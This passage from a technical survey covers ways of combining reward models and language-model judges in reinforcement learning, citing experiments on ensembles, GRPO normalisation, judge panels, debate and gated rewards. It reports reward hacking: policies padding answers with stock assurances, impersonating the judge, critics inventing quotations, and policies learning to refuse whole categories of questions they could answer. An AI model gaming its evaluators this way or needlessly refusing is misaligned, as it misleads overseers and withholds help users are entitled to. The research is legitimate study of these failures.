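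A compromise is to transform each score before adding them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms rewards so that their sum behaves like a logical AND, which means a response has to do reasonably well on every reward. Logarithms illustrate the idea, since scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5 but a much lower sum of logarithms. The effect is weaker than that of taking the minimum. In the three-judge example, adding logarithms would still score the response that fools one judge slightly higher than the honest one.

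The transformed sum led to better policies than the plain sum in that paper's experiments with two rewards. Some of the gain appeared when the policy had barely moved from its starting point and had little chance to exploit either reward, so that part probably came from better balance between them.

### Averaging weights and routing tasks

Running five reward models on every response takes more memory and computing time than running one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that this overhead is reduced but not eliminated when the reward models differ only in their LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a shared network.

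WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the reward models' internal weights instead of their scores, producing one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging reward models, credits WARM with more reliable scores on unfamiliar responses.

The averaged network returns only one score, however, so a developer can't take the minimum of several scores or measure disagreement between them. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that work on weight averaging had covered only reward models that share their pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. Averaging makes little sense across model families because their weights don't correspond to each other. A developer who chooses WARM therefore gives up variety in pretraining and model family, which is more useful than the variety that remains.

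DeepSeek-AI routed each prompt to an evaluator chosen for that prompt, but routing can also happen inside a single reward model. *UMM-RM* describes designs in which a gate chooses among specialised parts of the network. Neither form of routing adds redundancy.

### Two experiments from 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in a setup based on Gao and colleagues' experiment. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The main experiments used five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

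In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest combined score was kept. As the number of responses grew, the gold score never began to fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules still finished well above a typical single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

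Exploitation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues trained the policy for 3,000 steps with PPO. Taking the minimum score and penalising variance each reduced exploitation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. A policy trained on one reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and finished with a much lower gold score.

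The reward models' disagreement during training helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Under the mean, the policy was apparently finding responses that some reward models overrated and others didn't. Panels of four and five performed about equally well, and both usually beat panels of three.

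This setup favoured panels. The reward models learned from the gold model's own labels, so their errors came mostly from small networks, limited data and random noise. Human raters also have consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn them.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a more guarded conclusion. They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model into a reward model five times, changing only the random seed. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare panels whose members came from the same pretraining run with panels whose members came from different runs.

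The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out preference data but often disagreed about which output was best. The 3-billion-parameter models for summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't.

The next table shows the results when panels of five chose the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 chatbot replies. A win means a larger reward model scored the chosen response above one from the original policy.

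| Evaluator (3 billion parameters each) | Rule | Wins, summaries | Wins, chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | – | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five, same pretraining | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five, same pretraining | Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five, different pretraining | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five, different pretraining | Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Five, different pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
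| Five, different pretraining | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Pretraining the reward models differently raised the mean's win rate by 2.7 points on summaries and 1.1 points on chatbot replies. The mean was the best rule on both tasks at this model size. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries. Coste and colleagues had found stronger support for the cautious rules, possibly because they searched up to 12,500 responses instead of 64 and deliberately corrupted the labels.

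Different pretraining also helped in reinforcement learning. With 770-million-parameter reward models, scores combined by their mean, and the weakest KL penalty, the larger reward model gave the trained policy's summaries an average score of 2.04 for panels with different pretraining, 1.56 for panels with the same pretraining, and 1.43 for single reward models.

Panels of the smallest reward models didn't prevent exploitation, even when their members were pretrained differently. When Eisenstein and colleagues relaxed the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, the score fell from −0.34 to −0.82. These scores may make the panels look better than they are, because the larger reward model that assigned them learned from the same preference data. A separate language model, PaLM 2, detected more exploitation when it compared the responses.

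### Mistakes that every reward model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policy's writing that no panel had prevented. In the chatbot preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After training against a panel whose members had different pretraining, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries and roughly doubled the length of the passages they copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

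Every member of the panel had rewarded these habits. Reward models trained on the same data tend to disagree about responses close to their training examples, where the choice is difficult. Far from that data, they can all extrapolate the same pattern in the same way. A penalty for disagreement is then small when the policy has drifted furthest from the data.

Newer reward models from different developers share some weaknesses but not others. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on pairs of responses, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw, and measured how often each model preferred the sound one. On one pattern of fake or unsupported authority, the rates ranged from 34% to 98%, so a panel could include a model that resists it. When the flawed response left out necessary caveats, the rates ranged from 21% to 77%. Taking the minimum of the panel's scores offers much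 less protection there, because even the best model often prefers the flawed response.

### Six rules on the same answers

In 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared a wider set of rules on the same data. They had SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, write 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and five judges scored every answer. They then used each rule to pick one answer per problem.

Besides the mean, the minimum and a disagreement penalty, the comparison included the best single judge and two rules that estimate how the judges' errors are related. Covariance weighting gives less weight to judges whose errors add most to the panel's overall error. CARE (Zhao et al., 2026) is designed to separate true quality from hidden influences that judges share. Any choices or weights a rule needed were set using problems outside the 120-problem final test set.

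| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 problems |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

The three leading rules beat the plain mean by one problem, or 0.8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference was −1.7 to 4.2 points, so no rule reliably beat the mean.

Using a panel rather than a single judge made a clearer difference. Averaged over the five judges, a single judge chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points less often than the full panel (interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also overrated its chosen answers by 0.107 less on the judges' common scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Every other rule except covariance weighting overrated its choices more than the mean did.

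Only about 3% of the sampled answers were correct, and only about 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the samples. A test this small could easily miss a real advantage of a few points. It also covered only one task and one weak model, whose weights stayed fixed, so the policy never adapted to the judges. Without better evidence, the mean is a reasonable default when scores are on a common scale and optimisation is mild. Experiments by Coste and colleagues suggest adding a penalty or using the minimum when optimisation is stronger.

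### How GRPO distorts a sum of rewards

Developers also add up rewards for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity. GRPO then divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the total within its group. For two rewards, the variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 + r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

A reward with a much larger variance than the others dominates both the total and this divisor. If the rewards tend to move in opposite directions, their negative covariance can make the divisor very small. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that noise in the scores then turns into large advantages.

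The total also discards information. *GDPO*, an NVIDIA paper (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses. GRPO produces the same two advantages whether the responses' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though passing both checks is better than passing one. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that a response's advantage depends on its rewards only through their weighted sum.

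Their remedy, also called GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for response $i$, and $w_k$ is that reward's weight. A second normalisation across the whole training batch stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a reward model scores style from 0 to 10. The table compares the two calculations for a group of four responses, with equal weights and without the batch step.

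| Response | Verifier | Reward model | Advantage from the total | Advantage after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very plain | 1 | 2 | −1.30 | −0.26 |
| Correct, plain | 1 | 4 | −0.56 | +0.37 |
| Wrong, polished | 0 | 8 | +0.56 | −0.37 |
| Wrong, very polished | 0 | 10 | +1.30 | +0.26 |

With a simple sum of the scores, GRPO makes both wrong answers more probable and both correct ones less probable. Normalising each score separately gives the verifier equal influence and reverses the order of the two middle responses. The very polished wrong answer still becomes more probable, because polish can outweigh correctness when the two have equal influence.

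Normalising each judge's scores separately can also help when several judges assess the same quality, because it removes each judge's constant offset for the prompt and gives their scores the same spread. But it does this even when a judge barely distinguishes the responses, so small random differences in that judge's scores can count as much as real differences in another's.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on a task that required the model to call software tools in a fixed format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, instead of switching to GDPO, lowered accuracy to 29.3%, and the model never learned the format.

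*CorrGRPO* (2026) instead adjusts the divisor for correlations between rewards. Applied on top of GDPO, this adjustment multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same positive number, which changes the size of the training step but not which responses it favours. *CorrGRPO* claims only that the two methods are compatible.

### Putting one reward first

Giving one quality more weight in the reward doesn't always improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce formal descriptions of workflows. When the syntax score received 60% of the reward weight, a Llama model's syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662 because the model had settled on a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke syntax rules. A Qwen model responded somewhat to the weights, so the effect depends on the model.

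Liu and colleagues had a different problem when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Keeping answers short was easier than making them correct, so the model learned to be brief first and gave fewer correct answers. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points.

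Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this conditional reward led to 57.7% accuracy on AIME, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary length reward, though the share of overlong answers was also higher, at 12.3% instead of 0.2%. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were too long. Training with either reward therefore made the model briefer, but accuracy fell with the ordinary reward and rose somewhat with the conditional one.

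### Published training recipes

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 combine evaluators in several of these ways. DeepSeek-AI's recipe for R1 uses routing. For tool use, Liu and colleagues add a pass-or-fail format check to a score between −3 and 3 for matching the reference tool calls. Their recipe for code has three parts: the proportion of tests passed, a reward for running without errors, and a length reward that the policy receives only if every test passes.

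Other developers also normalise rewards separately when the rewards are harder to verify. *APE* (2026), which trains a model to improve prompts for image generators, does this when a vision-language model scores several test points. The scoring is similar to grading with a rubric, and separate normalisation keeps a failure on one point visible after the scores are combined. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* gradually raises the weight of a reward based on a knowledge graph, a structured record of objects and their relations. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses a weighted sum of normalised rewards to train a model that searches for information.

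These recipes balance several aims, and those for R1 and GDPO use only one evaluator for each quality. When one vision-language model scores every point of a rubric, misreading an image can affect several points at once. To get the protection of a panel, a developer has to have more than one judge score the same quality, then combine their scores before balancing that quality against the others.

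## What happened when models were trained against a panel of judges

During training, the policy changes its answers in response to the panel's scores, so the panel's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how accurate it will remain. Three studies from 2026 used a panel of language-model judges as the reward. In two of them, the policy learned to give wrong answers that most or all of the judges accepted. In the third, the judges rejected many of the same correct answers, and the policy stopped answering that kind of question.

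### Averaging four evaluators

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. An evaluator received the problem, the policy's solution and the final answer extracted from it, but no reference answer. It was prompted with "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first the policy evaluated itself, using its current weights. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely matching runs rewarded for correct answers.

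A judge without a reference answer can therefore teach a policy a good deal, although accuracy hardly rose in Wang's single-judge runs. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training far past the point where accuracy levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, containing empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion or repeating the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts think this exploited acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented.

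They next tried a panel of four: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. If $p_j$ is the probability that evaluator $j$ gives to "Yes", the reward was

$$r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \log p_j$$

Averaging the logarithms is stricter than averaging the probabilities. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher mean than four scores of 0.6, but a lower mean logarithm. The panel's reward rose more smoothly than the single evaluator's, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had again found stock phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly.

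This wasn't a strong panel. One member was the policy, and accuracy had already declined in an earlier run with SmolLM3 as the only evaluator. The training objective also had no KL penalty. Coste and colleagues had found that a panel of reward models stopped exploitation in reinforcement learning only when they added a small KL penalty. Rentschler and Roberts's result doesn't show whether the same combination would work with language-model judges.

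Giving the evaluator some correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, apparently with the policy again as its own sole evaluator, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The policy's input never includes the evaluation prompt, so the policy can't distinguish which of its responses the evaluator will compare with the correct answer.

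The form of the reward may explain why so few true answers were enough. Rentschler and Roberts subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by its standard deviation, so large differences in reward cause large updates. If a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary prompt, it adds 0.095 to the log-probability reward. An evaluator that is given the true answer might assign 0.99 to a right response and 0.001 to a wrong one, a reward difference of 6.9. One such prompt would then affect the update about as much as 72 ordinary ones. Standard GRPO rescales every group to the same spread, so it might need a larger share of true answers.

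### Requiring three model families to agree

Zhou tested a stricter reward in the self-play setup with suppressed reasoning, which counted an answer as correct only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. Before training, this panel accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers. After two rounds of training it accepted 73%, averaged over three runs, and the policy's accuracy hadn't changed.

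With a single judge, the share of wrong answers accepted had risen from 65% to 89%. The panel still accepted a smaller share at the end of training, but its rate rose by more. The policy's mistakes had become more convincing in general, since Qwen3-14B, a larger judge that had no part in the reward, accepted 56% of wrong answers before training against the panel and 85% afterwards.

Zhou explains this with a simple model. Suppose every judge responds to the same signal $s$, which is how plausible a wrong answer looks. Judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. For a panel of three, the chance that all accept a wrong answer is the average of the product of these probabilities, which can't be smaller than the product of their averages:

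$$\mathbb{E}[q_1 q_2 q_3] \ge \mathbb{E}[q_1]\,\mathbb{E}[q_2]\,\mathbb{E}[q_3]$$

The right-hand side is the share of wrong answers that fully independent judges would all accept. For example, suppose three judges each accept 20% of unconvincing wrong answers and 80% of convincing ones. If the two kinds are equally common, each judge accepts half of all wrong answers. Independent judges with that acceptance rate would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three all accept 26%. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the figure rises to 51%.

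A majority vote would do worse in this example, going from 50% to 90%. Zhou proves that the problem affects every rule under which an extra acceptance can't turn a pass into a fail, including votes, averages and the minimum. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to plausibility, so it doesn't cover a panel with a judge that runs the code or looks up the answer.

Panels of reward models at least reduced exploitation in experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, perhaps because the models' errors overlapped less, so averaging cancelled more of them.

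### Learning when to say "I don't know"

The policies in those runs always had to answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 814 runs to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept.

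Each run trained a model for 120 steps on 750 questions, using GRPO with a KL penalty. Yue and Vance then tested the model on about 750 new questions. They compared language-model judges, which saw no reference answer, with an answer key and with artificial graders whose mistakes they chose by hand.

Judges were too lenient at their normal thresholds. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, so the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold, in the strictest case until it accepted only 35% of the answers. At that level, the Qwen judge accepted an answer from the Llama policy only if it gave the answer a probability of being correct above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

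### Twelve verdicts that removed a category

Yue and Vance trained on 750 questions about the best-known subjects in PopQA, a large set of short factual questions. Seventeen of the 750 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Before training, the Llama policy answered 12 of these 17 correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers.

The policy then stopped answering such questions. Yue and Vance wrote a separate test about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of them in the training set. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all of the present-day ones. After training, it replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and 1% of the present-day ones.

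GRPO makes this possible because it rewards abstaining relative to a rejected answer. If seven responses to a question are "Belgrade", which the judge rejects, and one is "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The update also affects questions that the model represents similarly.

To check that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced only those verdicts in a fixed answer key with another judge's rejections. They trained two policies of each kind per setting.

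| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Former-state capitals Llama refuses | Former-state capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The refusals in the top row come partly from the key's strictness on other questions, which led the policies to abstain often. In a second test, which used a grader that accepted as many answers as the true answer key, Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when the grader rejected them. Llama abstained on less than a tenth of ordinary test questions in both cases.

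The policies also exaggerated patterns in their judges' errors. A strict judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained on its verdicts came close to following a rule about which questions to answer, refusing 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

Llama and Qwen still had the knowledge to answer most of the questions they had refused. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 95% of the cases where it had refused to answer, and Qwen did so in 90%.

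### A majority vote of five judges

Yue and Vance then built a panel of five judges, each a model with 8 to 13 billion parameters: Qwen3.5, Mistral-Nemo, Gemma-4, OLMo-2 and Granite-3.3. The panel accepted an answer if at least three judges did, and Yue and Vance set the thresholds so that it accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

By AUC, the usual measure, the panel was better than any of its members. It scored 0.96 on the Qwen policy's answers and 0.90 on Llama's, while the individual judges scored 0.90 to 0.94 and 0.82 to 0.87. But the panel rejected eleven of the twelve former-state answers for Qwen and ten for Llama. After training, the Qwen policy refused 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95%. The vote gave no protection, since four of the judges had caused losses of 53% to 82% for Qwen and 89% to 98% for Llama when used alone.

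Judges from different developers had mostly rejected the same correct answers, so a majority vote tended to reject them too. Llama's score against the true answers on new PopQA questions also fell, from 80.7 before training to 67.6 after, on a scale where answering everything correctly scores 100 and always abstaining scores 50.

The panel judged the answers the policies gave before training, and its verdicts stayed fixed afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a policy would find new wrong answers that fool all five judges. Freezing the verdicts probably didn't cause the refusals, because the Qwen policy had the same 82% loss with a frozen Qwen judge as with a live one.

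The panel's strictness matters more. The panel separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, so it could accept more answers. When Yue and Vance loosened it until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a 50% acceptance rate, it rejected only two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They didn't train a policy on this looser panel. Single judges that rejected two or fewer of the twelve had removed at most 12% of the category, so the looser panel might have avoided most of the damage for Qwen. The outcome for Llama is hard to predict, because the loss ranged from 5% to 65% with single judges that rejected four to six.

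### Why the usual figures missed the loss

A developer would normally track accuracy and how often the policy abstains. To test whether these measures would reveal the problem, Yue and Vance trained other policies with the answer key, rejecting some right answers at random, and then compared policies with similar abstention rates.

Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict single judges refused 25.5 whose answers they had known, and those trained with random rejections refused 26.6. The totals were close, but the strict judges concentrated the refusals in certain categories. Llama lost about half of the former-state capitals with random rejections and 89% to 98% of them with strict judges.

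Other categories besides former states were also affected. From 2,569 new PopQA questions, Yue and Vance selected those that asked which country something is in and that Llama had answered correctly and consistently before training. The strict judges' policies refused 83% of them, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

These results come from short factual questions, and the KL penalty limited how much the policies could change. Yue and Vance also looked for the same pattern in judges' scores of answers to harmless, open-ended requests. The judges' rejections didn't cluster by category, so Yue and Vance couldn't test whether a policy would learn to refuse requests from one category.

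### Rewarding the policy's own majority answer

Yue and Vance trained a model to abstain from answering without using a judge to score it. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer counted as correct during training. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

On new questions, these policies scored an average of 0.2 points below those trained with the true answer key, across six pairings of policy and dataset (95% interval 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The Qwen policies refused to answer for 9% of the former-state capitals they had known, and the Llama policies for 11%. Samples from one model share that model's faults, so this vote is no more independent than a panel of judges. It helps because it rewards the policy for answering questions it already answers consistently, and because it doesn't introduce another model's errors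 about whole categories.

The method fails when the policy is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, at least 29 of the Qwen policy's 32 samples had to agree before its answers were right half the time. A cutoff of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the policy finished 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the cutoff to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right cutoff requires some labelled questions.

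A single well-informed judge did better than five weaker ones, and policies trained with one also kept answering questions about capitals. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the only judge, the policies refused no questions about capitals they had known and scored 2.0 points more than with their own vote. With a Qwen judge that had access to the reference answers, they gained 3.1 points.

### Adding an opponent

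A second model can also be used to argue against the response. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights and no reference answers.

In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short argument against it before the judge decided. The critic's reward was $1-r$, where $r$ was the solver's reward. Training updated the policy in both roles.

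The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each response in both versions, and $r$ was the share in the solver's favour. The baseline was therefore already a kind of panel of eight samples from one model. Averaging the verdicts smooths out random variation but not the judge's systematic errors, which the policy exploited. Its solutions began to include text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% did so by 30% of the way through training. The reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth.

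With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% with a verifier that had the reference answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between judge and verifier. The stable accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

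Part of the delay may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. By any given step, the debate policy had received less training and so had less opportunity to exploit the judge. The comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of the critic.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Penalties for exceeding a limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations and claim that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level that the stronger judge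 reached with one critique.

Some simpler changes didn't help. Exploitation came sooner when the judge compared two solutions side by side. Critics with fixed weights did no better than having no critic, so training the critic alongside the solver seems to matter. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic increasingly misled the judge. They suggest that Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the policy because the problems in their study were easier.

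### Making the judge answer first

Zhou had more success changing how one judge reached its verdict. The Qwen3-4B judge accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers even when its prompt told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing.

Zhou then used a version of this as the reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's response and accepted only a matching answer. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, so it could accept a wrong answer on at most about 7% of them.

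Having the judge solve the task first prevented exploitation but didn't make the policy more accurate. This method also needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that a program can match. On programming problems, writing a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's selections worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

The policies trained by Zhou and by Rentschler and Roberts found wrong answers that their judges accepted, while Yue and Vance's policies learned to avoid right answers that their judges rejected. Making a judge stricter reduces the first problem but worsens the second, as the table shows for the Qwen judge and the Llama policy on PopQA.

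| Answers the judge accepts before training | New questions answered wrongly | Known answers refused per 100 new questions | Former-state capitals refused | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 0.1 | 0% | 81.7 |
| 64% | 6% | 12.0 | 42% | 81.0 |
| 49% | 2% | 29.7 | 88% | 74.3 |
| 37% | under 1% | 41.4 | 98% | 69.0 |

The second row is the most misleading. The score is almost the same as in the first row and the policy gives a third as many wrong answers, but it already no longer correctly answers two-fifths of the questions in a category it could answer before.

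A panel's voting rule involves the same trade-off. If five judges each rejected 10% of right answers independently, a majority vote would reject under 1% of them, while requiring all five to accept would reject 41%. A majority vote is therefore good at correcting one judge's mistaken rejection, but it can't correct one that three of the five share. Requiring unanimous acceptance is worse, because one judge's mistake is enough to reject a right answer.

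Errors that judges share also seem to spread further. In Yue and Vance's runs, a policy memorised wrong answers that only its own judge accepted, but just 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. When the comparison also counted wrong answers that other judges accepted, the figure was 26%. A panel that cancels only its members' separate mistakes would therefore remove the errors that spread least. The KL penalty probably helped to contain both kinds of error. In one run without the penalty, a smaller policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted it.

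The two failures also call for different uses of labelled answers. Stock phrases that fool an evaluator can appear in any answer, so checking a random 1% of prompts against true answers will catch some of them. The same random sample would correct only about 1% of the verdicts on capitals of former states. Llama still refused 85% of the questions in that category when the grader wrongly rejected just four of the twelve training answers, so a developer would have to know which kind of question to check.

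## Rejecting responses that fail a check

A gate removes the whole reward from any response that fails a check, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for the failure. In September 2024, Xu and colleagues at Meta introduced Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a training method built around gates. It combined constraints with a "mixture of judges", a set of specialised checks. Later papers have used the same form of reward for programs, rubrics and images. Some researchers have disputed how sharp the cut-off should be, and others have looked for ways to learn from prompts on which every response fails.

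### One step of CGPO

At each step, the policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch, and every judge assigned to that prompt type checks each one. A response that fails any check counts as a violation. An optimiser then updates the policy using the verdicts and the reward model's scores. The printed algorithm joins the verdicts with a logical OR, which would accept a response that passed only one check, but the text makes clear that a response must pass them all.

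When a judge is a language model, Xu and colleagues compare the probabilities it gives to two fixed words, one for a pass and one for a failure, and use the more likely word as the verdict. This avoids the randomness of sampling.

CGPO also divides the prompts into tasks, each with its own reward model, judges and optimiser settings. It computes an update for each task and adds the updates together with fixed weights. A developer still has to choose the weights, but the weights only balance tasks against each other, so they can't make up for a failed check. Tasks with exact judges, such as mathematics, get more responses per prompt and a looser limit on drift than general conversation does.

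### The gated reward

CGPO first compares each response $a$ with a baseline response $\bar a$ to the same prompt $s$. The baseline can be a worked example, the preferred response from a preference pair, or something the reference policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. The calibrated reward is

$$R_{\text{calib}}(s,a) = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,\bar a)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this approximates the probability that a rater would prefer the response to the baseline. A response that scores the same as the baseline gets 0.5, and one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88. Xu and colleagues give two reasons for this step. Raw scores for different prompts aren't comparable, and a single very large score could otherwise dominate an update.

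The gate then sets the reward to zero outside $\Sigma$, the set of prompt–response pairs that satisfy every requirement:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{calib}}(s,a) & \text{if } (s,a)\in\Sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Calibration also ensures that every response that passes the checks gets a higher reward than any that fails. Failing responses get zero, but raw scores can be negative. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the better of two answers to a safety question scored −0.44, so a failing response would have received a higher reward. The calibrated reward is always positive because it uses the logistic function.

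Suppose a policy writes four responses to a harmless mathematics question. The table compares their advantages under the reward model alone, a weighted sum that adds 0.25 for passing the checks, and a gate. Each advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward of the four.

| Response | Margin over baseline | Calibrated reward | Advantage, no checks | Advantage, weighted sum | Advantage, gate |
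|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but persuasive | 2 | 0.88 | +0.15 | +0.02 | −0.31 |
| Correct, plain | 0 | 0.50 | −0.23 | −0.11 | +0.19 |
| Correct, clear | 1 | 0.73 | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.42 |
| Needless refusal | 1.5 | 0.82 | +0.09 | −0.04 | −0.31 |

Without checks, training makes the wrong answer and the refusal more probable. The weighted sum partly corrects this, but it still makes the wrong answer slightly more probable and the plain correct answer less probable. The gate makes both correct answers more probable and both failures less probable.

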